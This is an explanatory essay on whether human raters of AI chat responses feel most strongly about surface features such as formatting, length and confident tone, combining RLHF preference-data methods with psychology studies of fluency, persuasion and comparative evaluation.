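# Do people feel strongest about the most superficial differences between AI responses?

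## What strength of preference is and how it is recorded

Developers train AI chat models partly on human judgments. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In some datasets, the rater also records how much better it is. Length, formatting and a confident tone can sway the choice. Whether they also lead to the strongest preferences is a separate question, which matters in practice because some training methods give strong preferences more influence than weak ones.

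Suppose someone asks how many days February had in 1900. One response answers 28 in a single line, explaining that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The other has a heading, a short history of the Gregorian calendar and the leap-year rule in bullet points, and concludes in bold that the month had 29 days because 1900 is divisible by 4. A rater who knows the rule will choose the short response, probably by a wide margin, while a rater who skims may choose the long one, perhaps by just as wide a margin. Both would then tick "much better", and their records would differ only in the direction of preference, meaning which response won.

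### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect large numbers of comparisons like this one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly. The judgments are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response only has to be better than the one beside it, and that sometimes both are wrong. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a rater may also reward confidence in a wrong answer.

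Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write it as follows, for a request x, responses y and y′, and a score r:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

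If the short February answer has a score of 2 and the long one a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose the short answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the short answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the long one, so a choice that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that agrees with them.

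The score gap is already a sort of strength, though the model infers it and nobody reports it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that this inference is unreliable when each pair gets only one judgment. With a hundred independent judgments of the February pair, 73 of them for the short answer, an analyst could calculate a gap of about 1. With a single judgment, a gap of 10 fits the data better than a gap of 1, and a gap of 100 fits better still. In practice, the gaps stay finite because a neural network tends to give similar responses similar scores, so comparisons of similar responses partly make up for the lack of repeated judgments.

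People may also make choices that no set of scores can fit, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the closest approximation the formula allows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting score as "not an absolute measurement device". These limits are one reason to look for evidence of strength beyond the choice itself.

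### Five measurements under one name

Strength of preference is how much a person prefers one response to another. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have used at least five indirect measures.

The simplest way to record strength of preference is to ask raters for a grade. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked raters whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and stored the answers as whole numbers from −3 to 3, leaving out zero so that raters had to choose one response. Other scales have five or eight points. Developers don't always use the grades they collect. Lambert notes that early work with an eight-point scale reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. A grade depends on what the rater is willing to report and on how they understand "much", which varies between raters. Wang and colleagues measured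 agreement on the raw grades at 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A grade of 3 records a stronger preference than a grade of 1, but nothing in the procedure makes it three times as strong. Suppose a felt difference has a size, and a rater reports 1 for anything up to 0.5, 2 for anything above that up to 2, and 3 for anything larger. The rater would grade differences of 0.4, 1 and 6 as 1, 2 and 3, and would give the same grades to differences of 0.4, 1 and 2.1. A second rater who draws the lines at 0.2 and 0.8 would report 2, 3 and 3 for either set. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) use grades in training and treat equal spacing as a default setting, not as a finding about raters.

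They also checked whether the grades carry information. In HelpSteer3, a successor dataset, they withheld one rater's judgment at a time and kept the cases where all the remaining raters agreed on the winner. The withheld judgment favored the same response 96.35% of the time when those raters' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and in all 2,065 cases when it was 2.5 or higher. Stronger grades therefore go with more consistent choices of winner, at least among pairs on which most raters already agree. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the test shows "neither equal cardinal spacing nor confidence calibration". A developer can avoid the spacing problem by asking which of two preferences is stronger, which ranks the preferences without measuring the distances between them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a language model to make this comparison.

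Instead of asking for a comparison, researchers can have raters score each response separately and then subtract one score from the other. This puts every response on the same scale, including responses that nobody has compared, but the measure is coarse. Wang and colleagues collected separate helpfulness ratings and direct preferences for the same pairs. The two measures correlated at 0.90, yet among pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response. The two methods can also disagree about which response is better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a psychological finding from 1971 that people will choose A over B and then give B a higher number.

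Agreement among raters measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly they feel it. If nine raters in ten choose the short February answer, a developer can predict the next rater's choice fairly well, but none of the nine may feel strongly about it. Kaufmann and colleagues use an index that combines agreement and strength in one number. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the losing response and divides by the number of raters. Four slight preferences for the same response give 0.5, and so do three clear preferences for it and one clear preference against it. Agreement also doesn't show that the winning response is correct. If headings attract every rater, they will all choose the response with headings, whether or not it is correct.

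How consistently one rater repeats a choice is closer to what the Bradley–Terry formula describes. On this reading, someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, corresponding to a score gap of about 1.1. Few datasets include repeated judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chat responses, ten participants judged a total of 75 of their own comparisons again after three days. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%). Stronger preferences were repeated more often, as expected, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

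Ratings can be far less stable than that. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They suggest that in such cases there is no preference to measure. More importantly, they warn that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency while measuring something other than what the developer intended. By the same logic, a rater who is consistently swayed by bullet points would also appear reliable.

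Response time can be recorded without asking raters an extra question. Psychologists explain it with drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the options differ more. Fast choices therefore tend to indicate strong preferences, and slow ones near-indifference. Both *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) use this pattern to learn from fewer comparisons. But a choice can also be slow because the rater reads slowly or the task is hard, and in one dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues examined, the recorded times probably also included the time raters spent writing justifications. The measure is particularly weak for judging surface features because long responses take longer to read, whatever the rater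 thinks of their length. And a rater who sees the headings in the February pair and clicks at once, without checking the date, would be recorded as having a strong preference.

### Surface and substance

A surface feature is a property of a response that can change without changing its claims, such as formatting, padding, tone or expressed confidence. Substance is what the response claims or does, including whether it is correct and complete and whether it follows the request. In the February pair, removing the heading, bullets and bold type would leave the error in place, while changing 29 to 28 would change the substance but hardly affect the response's appearance.

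The calendar history in the long answer is harder to classify. It adds claims, so it isn't strictly padding, but it is of little use to someone who wanted a number. On a different question, the same paragraph might supply what the short answer lacked. Length is therefore a surface feature when a response says the same thing in more words, but a sign of completeness when it covers more of what the person asked. Word counts don't distinguish these cases, so finding that raters favour longer responses doesn't by itself show that they favour padding.

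Formatting raises a similar difficulty. If the request asks for a table, supplying one is part of following the request, and the guidelines Wang and colleagues gave their raters said to treat it that way. Even when nobody asked, an itinerary divided by day is easier to use than one in a single block, so a person who prefers it is responding to a real benefit. Differences in expressed confidence can also be more than superficial. Two responses may give the same date, one with "probably" and the other with "certainly", but when a question has no definite answer, sounding certain misstates what anyone knows. The same guidelines told raters to prefer the response that expresses uncertainty in such cases.

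These guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They reserved "slightly better" for pairs with no difference in correctness or in following instructions. They called for "much better" when only one answer was correct, but also when there were major differences in readability and formatting. A 3 in the resulting data may therefore record a factual error or an unreadable page, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. If high grades go with correctness in such data, that is partly because raters followed the guidelines, so it is weaker evidence about what people would feel strongly about without such instructions.

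### Three claims that need different evidence

The suspicion that people feel strongest about superficial differences runs together three claims.

The claim about direction is that surface features affect which response raters choose. Researchers can test this most cleanly with counterfactual pairs, in which they change a response's formatting or tone but keep its claims, then check whether raters' choices shift. Statistically adjusting ordinary votes can also help if the analyst has an independent measure of substance.

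The strength claim is that surface features affect how strongly raters prefer the winning response, and affect it more than substance does. Testing this requires measurements of preference strength on pairs of responses that differ in both surface features and substance, with correctness judged by someone other than the rater. It also requires a common scale, and there is no natural one for comparing ten bullet points with one false date. Researchers can instead measure how much of the variation in preference strength each factor accounts for, but the result depends on the collection of responses. If nearly all of them are correct, correctness can't explain much of the variation, even if raters care deeply about it.

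The amplification claim is that strength-weighted training (any training in which strong preferences have more influence than weak ones) makes models favour surface features more than ordinary training would. The direct test is to train two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the grades and one without, and compare how much each rewards formatting or length when the substance is fixed. A further test would be to train chat models against each reward model and compare what they write.

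Evidence for the direction claim is much easier to gather than evidence for the strength claim, but it doesn't establish the strength claim. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs that differ only in formatting. The formatted response wins 70, and every rating is "slightly better". In another 100 pairs, one response contains an error. The correct response wins 90, and every rating is "much better", including those that favor the response with the error. Formatting affects direction in this example, but every strong preference comes from the pairs that differ in substance. Formatting could also affect strength without changing any winners, by turning "slightly better" into "much better" for responses that would have won anyway. A study that counted only wins would miss that effect.

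Whether weighting by strength amplifies the influence of formatting depends on which pairs raters grade higher. In the same invented example, the formatting pairs carry half the total weight if training counts every comparison equally. If it counts a grade of 3 three times as heavily as a grade of 1, their share falls to a quarter. If raters had instead given their 3s to the formatting pairs and their 1s to the errors, formatting's share would have risen to three quarters.

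## How easy reading and confident delivery pass for quality

Psychologists studied how presentation affects judgment decades before anyone compared chatbot responses. Their experiments suggest how a rater could mistake a neat or confident response for a good one without deciding that neatness matters more than truth. Only the experiments that collected graded answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7, are evidence of how strong a preference is. Even in those, each person usually saw only one version of a text and the researchers compared group averages, so a one-point gap may mean that presentation affected everyone's rating a little or a few people's ratings a lot.

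### From ease to truth

Fluency is the ease with which a person processes something. The usual account of its influence has three steps. Some property of a text, such as dark type or familiar wording, makes it easy to process. The reader feels the ease, generally without noticing where it comes from. The reader then treats the feeling as information about whatever they are judging, so they lean towards judging a statement true or liking what they are asked to rate. Wänke and Hansen cite evidence for both effects in *Relative Processing Fluency* (2015). Alter and Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review that ease has much the same effect on judgment whether it comes from clear print, simple language or memory.

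The mistake happens at the third step. The bullets and bold type do make the long February response easier to scan, and a rater is wrong only to treat that ease as evidence about the calendar.

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in red or blue, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the easier ones significantly more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so the experiment works like a counterfactual pair. But it measured how often students chose "true",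 which shows the direction of their judgments and not their strength.

The effect was also small. Its standardised size, the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread of the answers, was only 0.13. Repetition has a larger effect. People tend to judge a statement true more readily if they have encountered it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect, and Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies put its size at 0.49. If judgments in both conditions follow bell curves with the same spread, an effect of 0.49 means that a random judgment from the favoured condition is higher than a random one from the other about 64% of the time. For an effect of 0.13, the figure is about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect.

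So clear type on its own may do little more than break ties, while familiar content could matter more. Many people have heard that leap years come every four years, but fewer have heard about the exception for century years, so more readers will recognise the rule behind the wrong February response.

People may treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones. Suppose half of all statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel easy. A statement that feels easy then has a 60% chance of being true, up from 50%. Three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect* support this account. In the second, a training phase changed how ease and truth went together, and people's judgments reversed. In the third, people who had learned from colour contrast that statements that were easy to read were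 false applied the lesson to statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

By the same arithmetic, the habit could fail with AI responses. If 90% of true statements and 90% of false ones feel easy, an easy statement is no more likely to be true than any other. Readers are in roughly that position when a chat model writes its errors as smoothly as its correct answers.

Showing responses in pairs may strengthen the effect. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that ease of reading affects judgments more when it is unexpected, for instance when a clear statement follows several that were hard to read. If that is right, a smooth response would benefit from appearing beside an awkward one.

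### Long words, odd fonts and bad printing

If ease helps a text, unnecessary difficulty should hurt it, even when the writer meant to impress. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) first polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then took extracts from six applications to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective he could with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. Seventy-one students each read one version, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

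Oppenheimer counted an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1, then multiplied by the confidence rating. This gave a scale from −7 to 7 that closely resembles the preference grades in HelpSteer2. The original extracts averaged 0.67, a version with a third of the replacements averaged −0.17, and the fully inflated version averaged −2.1. Long words therefore lowered the score, but it is unclear from the average whether more readers rejected the inflated essays or whether those who would have rejected them anyway did so with more confidence.

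The statistics are also weaker than Oppenheimer presents them as being. He calls the difference between the three versions reliable, but the test he reports, F(2, 70) = 2.46, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The correlation of −0.24 between complexity and the combined score is significant at that level.

Mechanically replacing short words with longer ones might simply have made the essays worse. To check, Oppenheimer replaced long words with shorter ones in the abstract of a sociology dissertation. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. He also compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers who knew the author gave 6.5 to the simpler translation and 5.6 to the more complex one, and readers who thought the author was anonymous gave 4.7 and 4.0. As a rough comparison,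 simpler wording added less than one point, while Descartes's name added more than one and a half.

Learned-sounding vocabulary is also a surface feature, and here it lowered ratings, so a style that a developer might call "impressive" doesn't always raise a rater's opinion. Oppenheimer adds that his readers were well-educated students, and that experts may find the jargon of their own field easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

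Two further experiments tested the effect of the feeling of difficulty itself. In the first, 51 students read an essay in either Times New Roman or an italic decorative font. The instructions were in the same font as the essay, so that students wouldn't blame the author for it. The decorative font lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04, a difference that is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. In the second, Oppenheimer printed half the questionnaires on a printer that was low on toner. This time the faded, harder-to-read essay did better, averaging 2.0 on the scale from −7 to 7, against −1.8 for the clean one, and readers rated its author's intelligence 5.0 rather than 4.0.

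Oppenheimer's explanation is that people discount a feeling once they can see its source. Streaky print has an obvious cause unrelated to the applicant, so readers corrected for it, but by too much. If raters do the same, someone who notices that headings make a response seem better may mark it down by more than the headings raised its score, and instructions to ignore formatting could replace one bias with its opposite. But the experiment had only 27 students, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain.

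The claim that difficulty makes people reason more carefully has not held up well. In four experiments by Alter and colleagues (2007), hard-to-read print and even a furrowed brow appeared to reduce people's reliance on mental shortcuts and improve their performance on logic problems. In the best-known experiment, students solved more trick arithmetic questions when the print was hard to read. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment's data with data from 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the share of questions solved. Developers therefore have little reason to expect more careful ratings from making responses harder to read. This result isn't evidence against the separate finding that easy statements seem truer, which concerns how people interpret ease and not how hard they think.

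Some researchers doubt that changing how text is printed in laboratory experiments has effects that matter much elsewhere. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, published on the teaching site Improve with Metacognition, says these contrived effects are unlikely to harm the way students really study. It recommends looking at differences that occur naturally, such as how clearly a teacher presents the material.

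### The fluent lecturer

In a 2013 study, Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney filmed an instructor giving the same short scientific explanation twice. In one video she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes, and in the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more than those who saw the halting one, and they rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. When the researchers tested them, the two groups had learned about the same amount.

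Unlike the font experiments, this design measures the substance independently. A student's forecast of their own recall is a graded judgment of how much they learned from the explanation, and the test shows how much they did learn. Raters who judge how helpful a chatbot's explanation is are in much the same position, except that nobody tests them afterwards.

Later experiments came closer to ordinary teaching. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) had the same instructor give a 22-minute lecture in either a "strong, confident, and deliberate" or an uncertain and disengaged manner, and asked students to predict their test scores. Fluent delivery doesn't raise these predictions in every version of the experiment, but it raises ratings of the lecturer more reliably. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the original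 pattern again in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Students were more confident after a fluent lecture but had learned no more. Accents can have a similar effect. In one comparison, students found a native English speaker easier to understand and a more effective teacher than an instructor with a foreign accent, although both groups learned equally well.

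Outside the laboratory, the evidence is only correlational. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* reports that students in a real course gave higher ratings to their own learning and to their teacher when they found the teacher fluent. That could be the same illusion, but fluent teachers may also know the material better or have prepared more. Carpenter, Northern and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning*, describe a fluent lecture as smooth, confident and well polished. Because this description combines several surface features, the experiments can't separate the effect of confidence from that of smoothness.

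### Confident forecasts

Research on advisers isolates confidence more cleanly, because an adviser can express it as a number. In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, had college students read two fictional financial advisers' forecasts about whether stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the probabilities he gave roughly matched how often he was right. The other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. Both advisers judged the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release issued before the paper was published. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

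The students were giving up more accurate probabilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose two advisers predict that the same set of stocks will rise, and 70% of the stocks do. The calibrated adviser gives each stock a 70% chance of rising, and the overconfident one gives each 95%. A common penalty for such forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. The calibrated adviser's average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the overconfident adviser's is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Someone deciding how much money to risk would do better with the calibrated adviser's probabilities.

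Price and Stone call the students' reasoning a confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The two-thirds figure is a share of choices, so it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. The extreme adviser's confidence raised the students' estimates of his knowledge and, in the third experiment, of how many forecasts he had got right. Those estimates were correlated with their preference, so the students weren't knowingly trading accuracy for a confident manner. A rater misled in the same way would give a confident response a high mark for correctness as well as for style, and would sincerely report preferring it for its substance.

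*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in domains including financial advice and sports. The difference disappeared when other cues suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. Advisers who were less confident on average could also seem more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, presumably because experts know which predictions are hard.

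This seems to conflict with the earlier work. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking, leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. The conflict may arise because enjoying thought is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression, but recruiting thoughtful raters may not remove the bias. Finding out whether the heuristic carries over to AI responses requires experiments on those responses, which a later section discusses.

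### Length and the number of arguments

Knowledge and motivation play a part in nearly all of these results, and both are central to one theory of persuasion. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes by which a message changes someone's mind. On the central route, people examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue that is easier to judge, such as an attractive speaker or the number of reasons given. People need both motivation and ability to take the central route, and cues have more influence when either is missing.

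They give the example of a cigarette advertisement that promises twenty reasons why a brand is best. A smoker worried about tar might read the reasons, while a teenager who doesn't smoke might think slightly better of the brand simply because there are twenty. A long numbered list in a chatbot's response could influence a hurried rater the same way.

*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) reports the standard experiment. Students read a case for introducing a graduation exam, supported by three or nine arguments that were either strong or weak. Some learned that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it was ten years away. They then rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish. Students who thought the exam was ten years away responded to the number of arguments and not to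 their quality. For students who might have to take the exam, quality mattered, and extra arguments helped the case when they were strong and hurt it when they were weak.

Two other experiments had different results. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) compared six arguments with two. The number mattered to involved readers, which is easy to explain, since six good arguments give a careful reader more reason to agree than two. It made no difference to uninvolved readers, who responded to how likable the speaker was. This contradicts the later finding, and the reason may be that the difference between nine arguments and three is more noticeable than the difference between six and two, though neither experiment tested that. A 1987 study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine with three again, this time letting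 some students vote on their own exam questions to get them involved. The number of arguments had no significant effect on either group, possibly because talk of an exam had made everyone read carefully.

The number of arguments is an ambiguous feature, because a new argument adds substance. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) varied length while keeping the content nearly constant. First, 120 students listed what they knew and had done about environmental preservation. A week or two later, they read an interview in which a graduate student argued against preservation. Every version contained three arguments, which were either well supported or flimsy. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80, with essentially the same information in both, and test readers had rated the long and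 short versions as similar in strength.

The students rated their opinions on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers meant less support for preservation. Among the least informed students, those who had listed least, opinions averaged about 5.4 after the long messages and 3.9 after the short ones. Among the best informed, who had listed most, length made almost no difference, but opinions averaged about 4.0 after well-supported arguments and 2.8 after flimsy ones. Padding therefore moved the least informed readers by about 1.5 points, slightly more than the roughly 1.1 points by which good evidence moved the best informed. This comparison is only suggestive, because each combination of message and reader had between 8 and 14 students, and the test of whether length affected informed and uninformed readers differently was not significant.

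When Wood and colleagues asked directly how valid the arguments were, the least informed students rated the strong ones about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones 6.4, and length had no significant effect on these ratings. The students could recognise a weak argument when asked, but their opinions on preservation didn't reflect that judgment. If raters behave similarly, padding may sway their overall preferences even when it wouldn't sway their answers to a direct question about the quality of the reasoning.

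The theory of two routes also gives a reason to doubt that surface differences produce the strongest feelings. Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions reached by examining arguments to last longer and withstand challenge better than opinions based on cues. They suggest that people may also be more confident in opinions they remember having thought about. If so, a rater who found the wrong date in the February response should be surer of the verdict than one who was won over by its layout.

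But a preference can look strong when a rater records it and still be fragile. Petty and Cacioppo allow that a cue and an argument can change someone's opinion by the same amount, with the difference appearing only later. A grade of "much better", entered seconds after reading, would not show whether a cue or an argument produced it. Asking the same raters again days later might, if strong preferences based on layout or padding fade faster than those based on an error the rater found.

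## Why a visible difference can feel larger than an important one

Most of the experiments on clear print and padding showed each person a single text. Raters usually see two responses side by side, and the comparison can change which differences seem large. In the February pair, anyone can see at a glance that only one response has bullet points, but seeing that 29 is wrong takes knowledge or a calculation.

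### Contrast and attention

Salience is the degree to which a feature draws attention compared with its surroundings. The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, put the idea into mathematical form for choices between gambles. They propose that people give too much weight to the outcomes in which the two gambles' payoffs differ most. If one gamble pays x in some outcome and the other pays y, one formula they use for the salience of that outcome is

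|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a positive constant. A larger difference raises the result, and larger amounts lower it. With θ set to 100, a $100 difference scores 0.5 between $0 and $100, but only 0.02 between $2,400 and $2,500.

They apply the theory to a well-known puzzle. People choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain money, although the gamble is worth $2,409 on average. By the formula, salience is 0.02 for the outcome in which the gamble pays $2,500, 0.96 for the one in which it pays nothing, and zero for the one in which both options pay $2,400.

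The next step is to rank the outcomes by salience and reduce each one's weight according to its rank. If each step down the ranking halves an outcome's weight, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%, the 1% chance of nothing counts as about 3%, and the gamble seems to be worth only about $2,378. If the experimenter takes the 66% chance of $2,400 away from both options, most people switch to the riskier gamble. The most salient outcome is now the one in which that gamble pays $2,500 and the other pays nothing.

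The same formula can't establish which features of text are more salient, because bullet points and dates have no common unit, whereas payoffs in a gamble are all in dollars. The result depends on how someone chooses to turn each feature into a number. With θ set to 1, six bullet points against none scores 0.86, while 29 days against 28 scores only 0.02, even though an answer that is off by one day is still wrong. Counting a correct answer as 1 and an error as 0 raises the score to 0.5, and counting a correct answer as 10 raises it to 0.91, more than the bullet points.

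The analogy is also imperfect because an experimenter tells people exactly what each gamble pays, whereas a rater has to work out which date is correct, and an error can't stand out if nobody notices it. Even noticeable formatting, such as bullet points, affects raters' choices only if they like it or take it as a sign of quality, as people seem to do with text that is easy to read.

### What comparison reveals

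Comparing options side by side can also give the more important difference more weight. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both, and others saw only one.

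Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was intact and $20 if it was torn, according to *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, a Read the Sequences essay that retells the experiment for general readers. Students who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. The $4 gap in the first group could easily be chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two ways of judging was highly significant.

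Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they do know that a torn cover is a flaw. When they see both dictionaries and learn that one has twice as many entries, they give more weight to the number of entries and less to the cover.

Hsee tested how much students would pay for two CD players. One had better sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%) but held 5 discs instead of 20. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw only one player offered an average of $212 for the better-sounding one and $256 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered $228 for the better-sounding one and $204 for the larger one. Hsee told other students that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002%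 to 0.012%, and they valued the better-sounding player more highly whether they saw one player or both.

Knowing the scale can also change how strongly people judge. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an average rating of 5.13 for a score of 1,100 and 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the average ratings were 3.04 and 8.30. The same 300-point difference in scores produced a gap in ratings about seven times as large. Likewise, a rater who notices an error but doesn't know how serious it is may grade it mildly.

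These results suggest that comparing chatbot responses side by side can help raters notice differences in substance. A rater may not question "29 days" until they see another response that says 28 and realize that at least one must be wrong. Comparison can also expose an omission, since only one of the two responses mentions the exception for century years.

But the dictionary buyers had an easier task than the rater, because the seller's description gave the number of entries and everybody knew that more was better. A rater who sees two conflicting dates still has to check which is correct, and if both responses gave 29, there would be no conflict to notice. Comparison could also increase the influence of length. Few people know how long a good answer to a calendar question should be, but anyone can see that one response is four times as long as another. A messy layout is probably more like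 the torn cover, a flaw that people recognise without a comparison.

The 1999 review describes a later experiment by Hsee that tested something close to a surface feature, how full a cup of ice cream looked. One vendor put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that it overflowed, and another put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. People who saw one serving offered $2.26 for the overflowing cup and $1.66 for the larger serving. People who saw both offered $1.56 for the overflowing cup and $1.85 for the larger serving. The fuller-looking cup drew higher offers than the one with more ice cream only when people couldn't compare them.

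People's preference for more in side-by-side judgments may be the less reliable half of that pattern. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a psychology conference talk about repeating three of Hsee's experiments of this kind with 403 people, reports that in all three, people again preferred less when they judged the options separately. The evidence that they preferred more when they judged the options side by side, which resembles comparing two responses, was weaker. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, adds that such reversals don't establish whether either way of judging is reliable.

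### Differences that matter only side by side

Comparison can make small differences look important. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate, from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with its sales. One group rated four sales figures together, while each of the other students saw only one.

| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
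|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who compared all four | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Students who saw only one | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies to 240 added 5.2 points for the students who compared and 0.7 for those who didn't. Going from none to 80 added 1.7 points for those who compared and 5.0 for those who didn't. Hsee and Zhang distinguish differences of degree, such as more sales or fewer, from differences of kind, such as some sales or none. They argue that comparison exaggerates differences of degree and generally doesn't change differences of kind, though in this experiment it shrank the difference between selling no copies and selling 80.

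Some of the effect may come from the rating scale. A person who has to rate four figures from 1 to 9 has a reason to spread the ratings out, whether or not the differences feel large. Familiarity matters too. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades from A to D, which students know well, the two groups gave almost identical ratings.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants and reported mixed support for distinction bias. The poem-book result replicated, but the other experiment, in which people compared working through 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently show the exaggeration.

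In a third experiment by Hsee and Zhang, students were in much the same position as a rater choosing on a user's behalf. They chose one of two packages for other students, who would never learn about the alternative. One package was a 15-gram chocolate to eat while recalling a personal failure, and the other was a 5-gram chocolate to eat while recalling a success. 65% of the choosers picked the package with the larger chocolate, but students who received it rated their experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, while those who received the other package rated theirs at 2.41. The choosers had expected the size of the chocolate to matter a good deal, but it made no detectable difference to people who saw only one chocolate.

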